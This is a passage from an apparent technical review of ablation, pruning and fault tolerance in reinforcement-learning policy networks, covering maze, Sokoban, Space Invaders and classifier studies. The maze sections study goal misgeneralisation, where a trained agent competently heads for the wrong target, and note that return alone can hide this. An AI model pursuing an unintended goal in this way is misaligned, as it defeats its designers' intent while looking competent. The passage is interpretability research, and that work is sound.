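In all these studies, the network kept learning during or after the removal of weights. Vischer and colleagues retrained it from the beginning after every round of pruning, and Ma and colleagues removed the weights before training began. With gradual pruning and RLx2, training could repeatedly adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones. The agent also gathered new experience with its sparse network, so it could learn to handle situations caused by its own mistakes.

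When a finished policy suddenly loses weights, the remaining weights cannot adjust without retraining. Ul Abdeen and Jin came closer to testing this case by deleting weights from trained controllers without retraining them. Retraining after a fault can restore performance, but that measures recovery rather than immediate tolerance.

#### Pruning usually spares the largest weights

Faults can remove important weights as well as unimportant ones. Suppose a unit has 10 incoming weights of size 1 and 90 of size 0.05, and its inputs are independent and vary equally. Deleting the 90 small weights removes only about 2% of the variance in the unit's total input, while deleting 90 weights at random removes 90% of it on average. Both deletions produce 90% sparsity, but the unit responds almost as before only when the small weights are the ones deleted.

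The random deletions by Ma and colleagues avoid this problem but not the previous one, because all the training came after the deletions. Testing the effect of sudden damage would require deleting random weights from a trained agent and measuring its return before any further learning.

#### Most units remain

A network can lose 90% of its weights and still have almost all of its units able to contribute to the output. If an experimenter randomly deletes 90% of the weights between two layers of 256 units, each unit in the second layer keeps about 26 inputs on average. The chance that a particular unit loses all 256 is about 2 in a trillion.

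Removing units leaves a much smaller share of the weights than of the units. If a share q of the units survives in each of two neighbouring layers, only q² of the weights between them survive. Removing 90% of the units in each layer thus leaves 1% of those weights, while removing about 68% leaves 10%.

Guenter and Sideris (2025), in *Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, removed whole units from SAC agents during training. Each unit had a probability θ of being switched on at any update. Training raised θ for units that helped the agent and lowered it for units that did not justify the computation they required. When θ fell below 0.1, the method permanently deleted the unit. It also pruned an additional network that turned each of the agents' observations into a larger set of features.

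The table compares a large network after mild and strong pruning with the same network unpruned. The weight counts include only the weights needed to choose actions.

| Task | Weights left, mild pruning | Score kept | Weights left, strong pruning | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 12% | 97% | 1.6% | 79% |
| Ant | 23% | 95% | 3.9% | 77% |
| Hopper | 6% | 99% | 0.9% | 94% |
| Walker2d | 39% | 103% | 5.4% | 87% |

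These scores are somewhat optimistic, because each is the agent's highest in the last fifth of training. Hopper was the easiest task to prune both here and in the TD3 results from RLx2, but the other three tasks ranked differently in the two sets of results. Walker2d agents kept the most weights under mild pruning, but an RLx2 actor for the same robot needed only 3% of its weights.

This experiment comes closer than the others to testing the loss of units, but it still allowed the agent to adapt. Switching units on and off at random during training also prepared the network to work without some of them, much as dropout does. An experimenter could separate the effect of training from the original network's tolerance by training the large network normally, silencing the same number of units at once and testing it without further learning. Repeating this with random units and with the least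 active ones would show how much the choice of units matters.

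## A maze-solving agent whose goal is represented in several channels

Most of the experiments so far judged a damaged agent by its return. In a maze, however, an agent can score badly either because it gets lost or because it travels efficiently to the wrong place. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined an agent that sometimes did the latter. They found eleven channels that tracked the position of its intended target, and concluded that the network represented its goals in a redundant and distributed way.

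### Cheese in the top-right corner

The agent controls a mouse that looks for cheese. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained it with PPO on randomly generated mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right, so heading for the cheese and heading for the corner earned much the same reward. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend.

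Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen of these networks, each with a different size of cheese area, from a single square to 15 × 15. Mini and colleagues' findings about channels come from only the 5 × 5 network. It has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory, and its input is a 64 × 64 pixel image of the whole maze.

The researchers focused on decision squares, where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. In about 5,200 mazes with a decision square and the cheese outside the corner area, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, and more often when the cheese was close to the corner or to the decision square. A statistical model using three such distances predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes, so the layout partly determines which target the agent pursues. An ablation could therefore change which of the two targets the agent pursues without harming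 its ability to navigate.

### Eleven channels out of 128

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. Positions in each grid roughly match positions in the maze. When the researchers moved the cheese, a patch of positive values moved with it in eleven of the channels.

The researchers chose the eleven channels by eye, so they found the obvious cases but could have missed channels that mixed the cheese's position with other information.

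An earlier post by members of the same team, also titled *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, contains the only direct ablation of one of these channels. Setting channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes slightly but reliably weakened the agent's tendency to seek the cheese, with no other visible effect on its behaviour. The post does not quantify the change.

### Replacing activations with those from another maze

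In the main test, Mini and colleagues recorded the eleven channels' activations while the network processed one maze, then inserted them while it processed another. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the inserted activations should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, and should otherwise send the agent towards the cheese's position in the recorded maze.

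Across 200 mazes, inserting a different cheese position changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases. Inserting the same position changed it in 11%, so the channels also carry some other information that affects behaviour. The false position often requires the same action as the real one, and the agent may have been heading for the corner anyway, so the remaining 60% of cases do not show that backup channels corrected the false position.

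A second measure averaged the change in action probabilities over all open squares of a maze. The comparison of the two groups of eleven channels used 30 mazes. The single-channel figures come from the earlier post.

| Channels replaced | Change with cheese in the same place | Change with cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |
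| Channel 55 (cheese-tracking) | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 (not cheese-tracking) | 0.06% | 0.06% |

The cheese's position mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels, and even for them, most of the disturbance (0.88 out of 1.26) occurred when the position was the same. The researchers had expected a stronger result. They suggest that they may have picked channels with unusually large effects of every kind, which would make the random channels an unfair control. The average also includes many corridor squares where the agent would move the same way whatever its target, so the test at decision squares is more informative.

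### Steering with one activation or eleven

Mini and colleagues also tried to send the agent to squares they chose by setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at the matching grid position. The agent often went towards the chosen square, though the edit worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner.

To measure success, they calculated how likely the agent was to take each correct step along the shortest path to the chosen square, and took the geometric mean:

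path score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

where pᵢ is the probability of the correct action at step i and t is the number of steps. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone. It rose to 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0.

The relative gap widens over longer paths because the probabilities multiply. On a ten-step path, an agent with a score of 0.647 follows the shortest path throughout 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰), compared with 2.6% for a score of 0.695. The agent can still arrive after a detour, so neither figure is the chance of reaching the square.

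Placing real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they did not find. Alternatively, raising a single value may not closely match the pattern that real cheese produces in the same eleven channels.

### Removing the cheese from all 128 channels

Another intervention came closer to removing the target. The researchers placed the mouse at its starting position, ran the network on a maze with and without cheese, and called the difference in activations the "cheese vector". They then subtracted this vector at every step as the mouse moved through the maze.

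In 100 test mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. In many mazes the agent behaved just as it did when there was no cheese, and it still travelled towards the top right. Adding random numbers of a similar size instead made its movements somewhat incoherent. Subtracting the cheese vector had thus changed the agent's target but left its ability to navigate largely intact.

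### Are the eleven channels spare copies?

Several results fit the claim of redundancy, but they would also be expected if each channel held a different part of the information, with no spare copies. Eleven channels respond to the same object, silencing one has only a slight effect, and editing all of them steers the agent better than editing one. The steering experiments are particularly weak evidence because they added a signal instead of removing one. They also used mazes without cheese, so when one channel was edited, the other ten did not indicate a competing position.

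The channels also seem not to be interchangeable. In the earlier post, editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 had a very different effect, limited to certain parts of the maze. An analysis of how later layers responded to the channels also suggested that those layers use 42 and 55 differently. In the table above, channel 55 alone has about a third of the position-dependent effect of all eleven (0.13 out of 0.38 percentage points), if the two sets of measurements are comparable.

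No one appears to have published a test that silences the eleven channels in groups. Such a test would help to show whether the channels are redundant or each hold a different part of the information about the goal. If they are redundant, silencing any one should barely affect the agent's choice at decision squares, while silencing all eleven should greatly weaken its preference for cheese. If each holds a different part, the preference should weaken steadily as more channels are silenced. If the agent still seeks cheese with all eleven silenced, then either the information is available elsewhere or these channels matter less than they seem to.

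A reader of the earlier post raised a different objection, that channel 55 may encode only where the cheese is, not the agent's motivation to get it. Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, replied that a motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations like this one, and that changing where the network locates the cheese is one way of redirecting the agent. The distinction still matters for redundancy, because a network could have eleven records of the cheese's position but only one mechanism that weighs the cheese against the corner. Losing that mechanism would change the agent's target no matter how many records remained.

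It is also unclear whether the finding holds for other agents. Mini and colleagues statistically analysed the behaviour of thirteen of the fifteen networks, and in all thirteen the agent was less likely to seek cheese that was far from the corner. But they did not report searching for cheese-tracking channels in the other networks.

### How return can hide a change of target

If an ablation removed all information about the cheese from the network, the agent would still go to the top-right area in mazes like those used in training. It would often come across the cheese there, so its return might hardly fall. Testing with the cheese elsewhere would reveal the damage, but the return would not show what kind of damage it was.

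For example, suppose the intact agent reaches the cheese in 70% of episodes, the corner in 28% and neither in 2%. After one ablation, the figures are 40%, 58% and 2%. After a different ablation of the intact agent, they are 40%, 16% and 44%. With a reward of 10 for the cheese, both damaged agents have an average return of 4, but the first has changed its target and the second has lost much of its ability to navigate.

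An ablation can even raise the return by weakening the wrong goal. In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, Betley (2023) silenced channel 121 in the last convolutional layer of the same network. When this channel is highly active, the mouse nearly always goes up. In mazes like those used in training, going up at those moments is almost always the way to the cheese, but in other mazes it often leads to the corner instead.

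Betley tested the agent on 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, level with the mouse's starting position. Silencing the channel raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 52%. The agent reached the cheese in 15.7% of mazes where it had previously failed, and failed in 3.5% where it had previously succeeded. This improvement depends on the choice of mazes, since moving up was seldom useful in them. The same ablation would probably hurt performance in mazes with the cheese at the top.

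#### Measuring preference and ability separately

Other maze studies use measures that could also be used in ablation experiments. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, placed agents in mazes with two objects and recorded how often they reached each object first and how often they reached neither within 200 steps. The first two rates show which object the agent prefers, and the third roughly indicates whether it can still reach a target. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects, with agents from more than 100 training sequences.

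Reaching a target is a weak test of ability if the time limit is generous. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that an agent moving at random in a 5 × 5 maze usually reached a goal object before time ran out. The random agent took 96 steps on average, compared with 4 for a trained agent. Because the only reward was 10 points for reaching the goal, an agent that had lost nearly all its skill would earn nearly the same return as an intact one but take many more steps.

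*Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) shows that an agent's behaviour can change while its performance stays almost the same. The agents in the study could reach a goal by an upper or a lower route. Adding a fixed set of values to the hidden layers raised the probability of taking the upper route from 0.43 to 0.82, but increased the average path length only from 4.36 to 4.54 steps.

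The researchers chose the values by calculating which changes in activation would make the desired actions more likely. Subtracting the average activations on one route from those on the other, a method similar to the cheese vector, left the probability at 0.41. The agent's observation at the fork is the same whichever way it then goes, so the activations there do not differ. The cheese vector avoids this problem because it compares an image with cheese to one without.

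### Plans spread over channels in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with three recurrent convolutional layers of 32 channels each. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the agent's plan from its activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

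The probes worked about equally well on all three layers. To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They then changed the activations in one layer at a time to represent the long route. A trial counted as a success only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level.

| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same, with random changes | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same, with random changes |
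|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results from the random changes varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 points, but the plan-based changes clearly did better. The detours would barely lower the agent's return. A related Sokoban agent received a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box on a target, and lost 0.1 per step. Adding six steps to a 30-step solution would lower its return only from 11 to 10.4.

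The plan can be read from three layers, but changing one layer was usually enough to alter the plan, probably because the layers continually pass information to one another. If the three layers held independent copies, the two unaltered layers should have resisted the change.

#### Silencing the channels that hold the plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to study individual channels in another agent of the same design. Of its 96 channels, 59 were what they call path channels, which represented future movements of the boxes or the player. To ablate a channel, they set its previous value to zero and recalculated its activation from the previous observation alone. This erased the channel's long-term information but kept the results of short-term computation.

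| Channels ablated | Drop in share of levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The plan is therefore spread over many channels, as the cheese's position is in the maze agent, but this experiment gives little evidence of spare copies. The 37 randomly chosen channels made up 63% of the path channels and caused 72% of the full drop. Interchangeable copies should have offered more protection, because three to six channels track box movements in each direction, and at least 57% of random draws would leave at least one working for each direction.

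Taufeeque and colleagues describe the channels as redundant, but their two reasons for having several per direction suggest that the channels do different jobs. First, each convolution can extend a plan by only one square, so having channels in several layers lets the plan spread faster. Second, some channels represent roughly the next 10 steps and others represent steps 10 to 50, so the agent can plan for two boxes that must cross the same square in different directions at different times. Losing one of these channels might do no harm in an easy level but ruin a plan in a difficult one.

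Far fewer channels pass the agent's next move to the final layers: only four, one for each direction. Editing them made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 99.7% of cases. Yet ablating the group of 37 channels that includes them lowered the success rate by only 10.5%. The ablation probably did little harm because these channels mainly hold short-term information, which it left in place. The result therefore doesn't show that the agent could do without them.

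The general structure appeared in other seeds. In each of five independently trained networks, an automatic method found between 28 and 38 channels that predicted future movements and three or four that relayed the next move. Taufeeque and colleagues report ablation results for only one of the five, so how well the networks tolerate ablation may vary between seeds.

Very different architectures may be harder to redirect. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar test on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model choosing moves on a grid. The researchers replaced activations in one layer with those from a run in which the goal or the agent was in a different position. The model's chosen action did not change in any of 456 trials. The position may have been available from several layers, or the replacements may have missed the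 activations that determined the action.

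## An arcade-playing network with units removed in combination

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) reports a test of removing network parts in groups, which Mini and colleagues did not do with their cheese-tracking channels. Fakhar and Hilgetag used a much smaller agent and cut its units and connections one at a time, then in tens of thousands of combinations. The two methods gave different results for which parts mattered most.

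### A Space Invaders player with 19 units

In the Atari game Space Invaders, the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. A network, trained beforehand on frames from random play, compresses each frame into six numbers. The policy network receives the numbers for two frames, because a single frame does not show which way a shot is travelling. Its 19 units are 12 inputs, six outputs (one per action) and one hidden unit. The units have 51 connections, some of which form loops.

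Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved the policy with NEAT, an algorithm that changes a network's wiring as well as its weights, instead of using gradient-based reinforcement learning. In each generation, 128 networks played the game, and the algorithm combined and randomly altered the 30% with the highest scores to produce the next 128. NEAT never calculated how each weight affected the score. After 32 evolutionary runs of up to 128 generations, the researchers kept the network with the highest score, 1,300.

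That score was probably due largely to luck, since the same network averaged only 337 in later games. Random play averages 148 and a human player 1,652. When Fakhar and Hilgetag fed the network noise in place of the game, it averaged 175, so about half of its usual score did not depend on input from the game.

### One cut at a time

To remove a unit, the researchers disabled every connection into and out of it, and they did not retrain the network. They tested the removal of each of the 19 units and 51 connections in 512 trials of 16 games, or 8,192 games per removal. Chance therefore affected the results much less than in Meyes and colleagues' study, which recorded one episode per ablation.

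Removing a single unit hardly changed the score in most cases. Removing input −1 or input −9 lowered it the most. Removing unit 4 or input −5 raised the score, as some ablations did in the swing-up agents.

The most damaging connection to lose was a loop through which unit 0 feeds its output back into itself. Yet removing unit 0 with all 11 of its connections, including the loop, did no harm. Removing units or connections one at a time could not explain why losing only the loop was worse than losing the whole unit.

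### The Shapley value

Fakhar and Hilgetag then turned to the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns among its members. Imagine silencing every unit, then restoring them one by one in some order and recording how much the score changes when unit i returns. The Shapley value φᵢ is the average of that change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ_R [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

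Here n is the number of units, R runs over all n! orders, S is the set of units restored before unit i, and v(S) is the score when only the units in S are working.

Suppose units A and B carry the same signal, unit C is idle, and the agent scores 100 if A or B survives and 0 otherwise. Removing any one unit leaves the score at 100, so single ablations give all three an importance of 0. The Shapley calculation, which averages a unit's effect over every order in which the units could be removed, gives A and B 50 each and C 0.

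| Order of restoration | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, explain that this formula is the only way of dividing the whole score that gives idle units nothing, gives interchangeable units equal shares, and makes each unit's shares of separate scores add up to its share of their total.

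Equal shares do not prove redundancy, however. If the agent scored 100 only when A and B both survived, their Shapley values would again be 50 each, but removing either one would now cost 100 points. The two cases differ in their interaction, which Fakhar and Hilgetag define as

interaction = φ(A and B as one unit) − φ(A with B silenced) − φ(B with A silenced)

The interaction is 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 for the spare copies and 100 − 0 − 0 = +100 for the pair that must work together. A negative interaction indicates overlap, and a positive one indicates synergy.

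The values always add up to the intact score minus the score with everything silenced. Fakhar and Hilgetag treat the total as 337, which is correct only if a disconnected network scores zero. Such a network would repeat one action, which might still earn points.

### How the rankings differed

With 19 units there are 524,288 possible combinations, and with 51 connections there are about 2 × 10^15. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore sampled 1,000 random orders of the units and 1,000 of the connections, which gave about 70,000 combinations. They tested each combination in 16 games, for a total of roughly 1.1 million games.

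| Part of the network | Effect of cutting it alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 0 | Almost none | Highest of all units |
| Input −4 | Small | Negative |
| Connection from unit 0 to itself | Largest drop of all connections | Highest of all connections |
| Connection from input −4 to unit 0 | Almost none | Large and negative |

In both the single cuts and the Shapley values, most parts of the network contributed little, and the loop mattered most among the connections. The results differed for unit 0. They also differed on which parts held the agent back, which were unit 4 and input −5 according to the single cuts but input −4 according to the Shapley values.

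Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much removing each unit changed the correlations among the units' activations. The removals that changed these correlations most also tended to lower the score most, which seemed to support the results from single removals. But the size of the change was unrelated to the units' Shapley values, which are based on removing units in combination. The change in correlations and the drop in score can thus agree because both come from removing one unit at a time.

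### A second cut that restores play

Unit 0 is the output for "no action". Input −4 excites it, and the loop restrains it. Without the loop, unit 0 becomes overactive, and the agent too often does nothing while the aliens shoot at it. Also cutting the connection from input −4 removes the excitation, and the agent plays normally again.

| Input −4 to unit 0 | Loop on unit 0 | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Normal |
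| Cut | Intact | Normal |
| Intact | Cut | Impaired |
| Cut | Cut | Normal |

Neuroscientists call this the Sprague effect, after experiments on cats in which a second brain lesion reversed a deficit that the first had caused.

The table also explains the Shapley values. If normal play scores 100 and impaired play scores 0, the loop adds 100 when the input is present and nothing when it is absent, for an average of +50. The input lowers the score by 100 when the loop is absent and has no effect when it is present, for an average of −50. Their interaction is +100, which counts as synergy. This label could mislead, because the agent plays as well without the two connections as it does with both.

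This mechanism explains the connections but not the top ranking of unit 0. Removing that unit cuts the loop and its input together, so removing whole units never produced the harmful state, in which the input is active and the loop is missing. Unit 0 must have helped damaged networks in some other way. It is also unclear how the loop restrains the unit. According to the wiring diagram, unit 0 responds to the largest of its inputs instead of their sum, and a negative signal cannot lower a maximum set by a positive one.

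Fakhar and Hilgetag consider the arrangement inefficient because evolution added a loop to cancel a harmful input when it could have removed the input. Gradient-based training can directly weaken a connection that lowers the return, so this particular arrangement may be less common in ordinary agents. However, the units that push a cart left and right suggest that opposing signals in general are not less common in those agents, and losing one side can do more harm than losing both.

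### What this means for removing one unit at a time

Ablating a unit may change nothing even when the unit is active and has no backup, because another part of the network may already be suppressing its effect, as the loop did with input −4. Such a unit is a hidden risk because it will do damage if the suppressing part fails.

An ablation that harms performance is also ambiguous. The loop was vital only because it cancelled a signal the agent did not need. The few first-layer channels that mattered so much to Dai and colleagues' Jaco agents might carry essential information about the target, or they might counteract other channels. Testing each of them again with other channels silenced would help distinguish these explanations.

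Cumulative ablation curves can also fall and then rise. Play worsens when an experimenter cuts the loop, then recovers when they later cut the connection from input −4. Averaging the curves from many random ablation orders hides this recovery.

Fakhar and Hilgetag describe the results of single cuts as biased, but single cuts are the right measure for finding which single fault would stop this agent from playing well. They correctly identify the loop and show that losing unit 0 is harmless. Shapley values cover a broader range of damage, giving equal weight to every possible number of missing parts. With 51 connections, the case in which all the others still work counts for only 1/51 of the average, or about 2%. In a typical case, about half of the other connections are missing.

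Shapley values can also make a function look unimportant when several units duplicate it. If ten units carry identical copies of a signal that adds 100 points to the score, each has a Shapley value of 10, although removing all ten would lower the score by 100.

This evidence comes from one network that played one game poorly. Fakhar and Hilgetag did not report lesions to the other 31 networks from their evolutionary runs, so it is unknown how often such pairs arise.

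### Earlier work on evolved agents

The method grew out of research on simulated animals. In 2000, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, studied agents that had evolved to find food and navigate. They gave each unit a contribution cᵢ and predicted the agent's performance p after any combination of lesions as

p = f(sum of cᵢ over the intact units)

where f is a curve that never falls as the sum increases. An algorithm chose the contributions and the curve that best fitted a sample of lesion experiments.

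The researchers first tested the new algorithm on a ten-unit network that they had built by hand to include redundancy. Removing one unit at a time did not reveal the importance of three redundant units. The algorithm identified them using results from 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations, and its predictions for 230 test combinations correlated at 0.998 with the true results. For three evolved agents, the correlations were all above 0.99.

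All three agents had a "command neuron" that switched the network between modes of behaviour, and its contribution was high in every agent. The contributions of other units varied more. Units that drove movement contributed almost nothing beyond that role in an agent with a position sensor, but they were important in two agents that used feedback from their own movements as a form of memory. Findings about the most important unit might therefore hold across evolved agents even when findings about other units do not.

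Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, developed the approach further and found that it predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than single lesions did. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, then replaced the fitted contributions with Shapley values, whose definition does not depend on a choice of curve. Their method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, is the one Fakhar and Hilgetag used. Keinan's group tested it on a model of the lamprey swimming circuit and on experiments that temporarily disabled parts of cats' brains by cooling them. In *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006), they extended it to foraging agents with up to 100 elements.

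When experiments are scarce, a statistical model can fill in the missing combinations. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) used the results of 31 combinations of lesions to eight pairs of neurons in the worm *C. elegans* to predict the results of all 256. In tests on combinations held back from the model, the model explained 65% to 80% of the variation in how well the worms moved towards a chemical. The Shapley values are usually more accurate than the individual predictions, because averaging partly cancels their errors.

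### The cost of testing combinations

Sampling makes Shapley values practical to compute, but its precision improves slowly. With m random orders, the standard error is the standard deviation of a unit's effect divided by √m. If that standard deviation is 100 points, 1,000 orders give a standard error of about 3 points and 100 orders give 10. Fakhar and Hilgetag used only 100 orders per element for the interactions between connections, because 51 connections form 1,275 pairs. They then looked for restoring pairs only among interactions more than two standard deviations from the average, a threshold they acknowledge was arbitrary.

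Testing larger policies would take many more episodes. The actors in Meyes and colleagues' study had 700 hidden units, so 1,000 orders with 16 episodes per combination would take about 11 million episodes.

Ghorbani and Zou reduced the computation for image classifiers in two ways. They removed channels one after another and stopped once the network performed so badly that further removals seemed pointless, which made the calculation almost ten times faster. They also stopped sampling a channel once it was clear whether it belonged among the 100 most important. In a network of 2,976 channels, this reduced the samples for most channels from around 100,000 to fewer than 10,000. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same two shortcuts.

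Removing the 20 channels with the highest values under the method, out of 17,216 in the classifier Inception-v3, cut accuracy from 74% to 8%, while removing 20 at random had no effect.

Stopping early is riskier with an agent like the Space Invaders player. If the loop is removed first and the score falls below the threshold, the calculation stops before testing the removal of input −4's connection, which would restore play. The threshold also has to allow for points an agent can earn by repeating a single action, as in Freeway.

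#### Testing every combination in a small group

Another option is to choose a small group of units and test all its subsets. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did this with six units in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. These units make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". After silencing nearly all the other units in the same layers' feed-forward blocks, they measured how far the model's word probabilities moved from their original values (0 means no change). The distance was 0.06 with all six units working, at most 0.07 after the loss of any one, and 4.56 after the loss of all six. Removing units one at a time would therefore have made all six seem almost unimportant. In another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, the loss of one unit raised the distance from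 0.05 to 7.37, so the remaining units do not always compensate for a loss.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 units in three small language models. Replacing a group's activations with those from a related question often changed the model's answer, for example from "Scar" to "Simba" in a riddle about *The Lion King*. In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing the whole group changed the answer, replacing either of two subsets with no units in common was enough to change it. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of units (about 1%) interacted strongly. This figure may be too low for networks in general, because Yavuz picked units that push the answer in the same direction, which leaves out pairs that cancel each other.

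A group test can also miss backups outside the group. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the three main components for one task from GPT-2 small together did about as much damage as expected from removing each one separately. The redundancy became visible only when the removed group included their backups.

### Why activity is a poor guide

In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) compared units' activity with their Shapley values in a recurrent network of 36 hidden units. The network's task was to continue a chaotic series of numbers. They calculated the values at every time step, so that the units' contributions added up to the network's output at that step.

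One unit looked almost inactive, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007, but it contributed heavily to the output. Across the network, the correlation between a unit's activity and its contribution ranged from positive to negative. Differences in the units' output weights explain part of the mismatch. This pattern appeared in 50 repetitions with different seeds.

The choice of task and network may exaggerate the mismatch between a unit's activity and its importance. Small disturbances grow quickly in a chaotic series, and this network took its own output as input, so silencing even a minor unit could greatly change the later output. But Fakhar and colleagues also found a mismatch in a second network, which produced regular waves at a requested frequency. In both networks, the hidden weights were random and training adjusted only the output weights. In a fully trained policy, a unit's activity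 might match its importance more closely.

For policy networks, the result is a further reason to distrust activity thresholds such as Norton's 0.01. High activity can also mislead. In Aharonov-Barki and colleagues' hand-built network, one unit's activity closely followed performance even though the unit had no significant effect on performance.

### Larger networks

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) extends the Shapley method to networks with many outputs, such as the pixels of an image. The extended method gives each unit a map of its contribution to every output instead of a single number. The paper applies it to small fully connected networks, an image generator and the language model Mixtral 8x7B.

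In Mixtral, researchers measured the contributions of its 256 "experts", sub-networks with thousands of units each. Even at this coarse scale, removing the experts one by one in 1,000 random orders involves about 256,000 combinations.

The same grouping would make the method practical for a policy network. Dividing a 700-unit actor into 20 groups of 35 would reduce the number of combinations for 1,000 orders from 700,000 to 20,000. However, a group's value can't be used to detect backups within the group. If two copies of a signal are in the same group, the group will look indispensable even though the agent could lose either copy without harm.

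## Image classifiers and the link between ablation and generalisation

Researchers can ablate and compare hundreds of image classifiers because testing each one only requires it to label a stored set of images, whereas testing an agent requires it to play whole episodes. Morcos and colleagues did this with classifiers in 2018 and found that the networks that best tolerated the loss of units also tended to be the best at labelling new images. If policies behave the same way, silencing units on familiar levels of a game might predict how well an agent will play unfamiliar ones.

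### Networks trained on shuffled labels

Morcos and colleagues trained three kinds of network: a fully connected one for MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional one for CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and a 50-layer one for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). For some networks they shuffled part or all of the training labels, so that a picture of a frog might carry the label "truck". Shuffled labels have no connection to the pictures, so a network can get them right only by memorising them.

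The researchers then silenced units in random order and measured accuracy on the training images, because a network trained on fully shuffled labels can only guess the labels of new images. All the networks started near 100%. Those trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner, although more shuffling did not always mean a faster fall. In the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the researchers silenced units only in the last three layers. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding random noise to every unit also hurt the memorising networks more.

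Their explanation is that one rule can cover thousands of images, while memorised labels take up additional capacity. A random ablation is therefore more likely to hit something that a memorising network needs. In the simplified model introduced with cumulative ablation curves, the chance that everything necessary survives is (1 − f^k)^m. With 10% of units removed (f = 0.1) and a single copy of each piece of information (k = 1), that chance is 73% for a network that needs 3 pieces (m = 3) and 4% for one that needs 30. A network can therefore have a flatter curve because it needs less information, even if it stores no backup copies.

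*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) supports part of this account. It found that a memorised example often depends on a small set of units spread across layers. The researchers then devised a form of dropout that confined memorisation to a reserved group of units. Silencing that group cut accuracy on mislabelled digits from 100% to 0.1% but had little effect on accuracy on correctly labelled ones.

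However, networks do not always use separate units for memorisation. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", some of which were given wrong answers that the models had to memorise. A model must work out who the mentor is to answer an unseen question, but could in principle recall a memorised answer without that step. Yet disrupting the model's representation of the mentor also damaged its recall of memorised answers.

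### Two hundred networks with the same architecture

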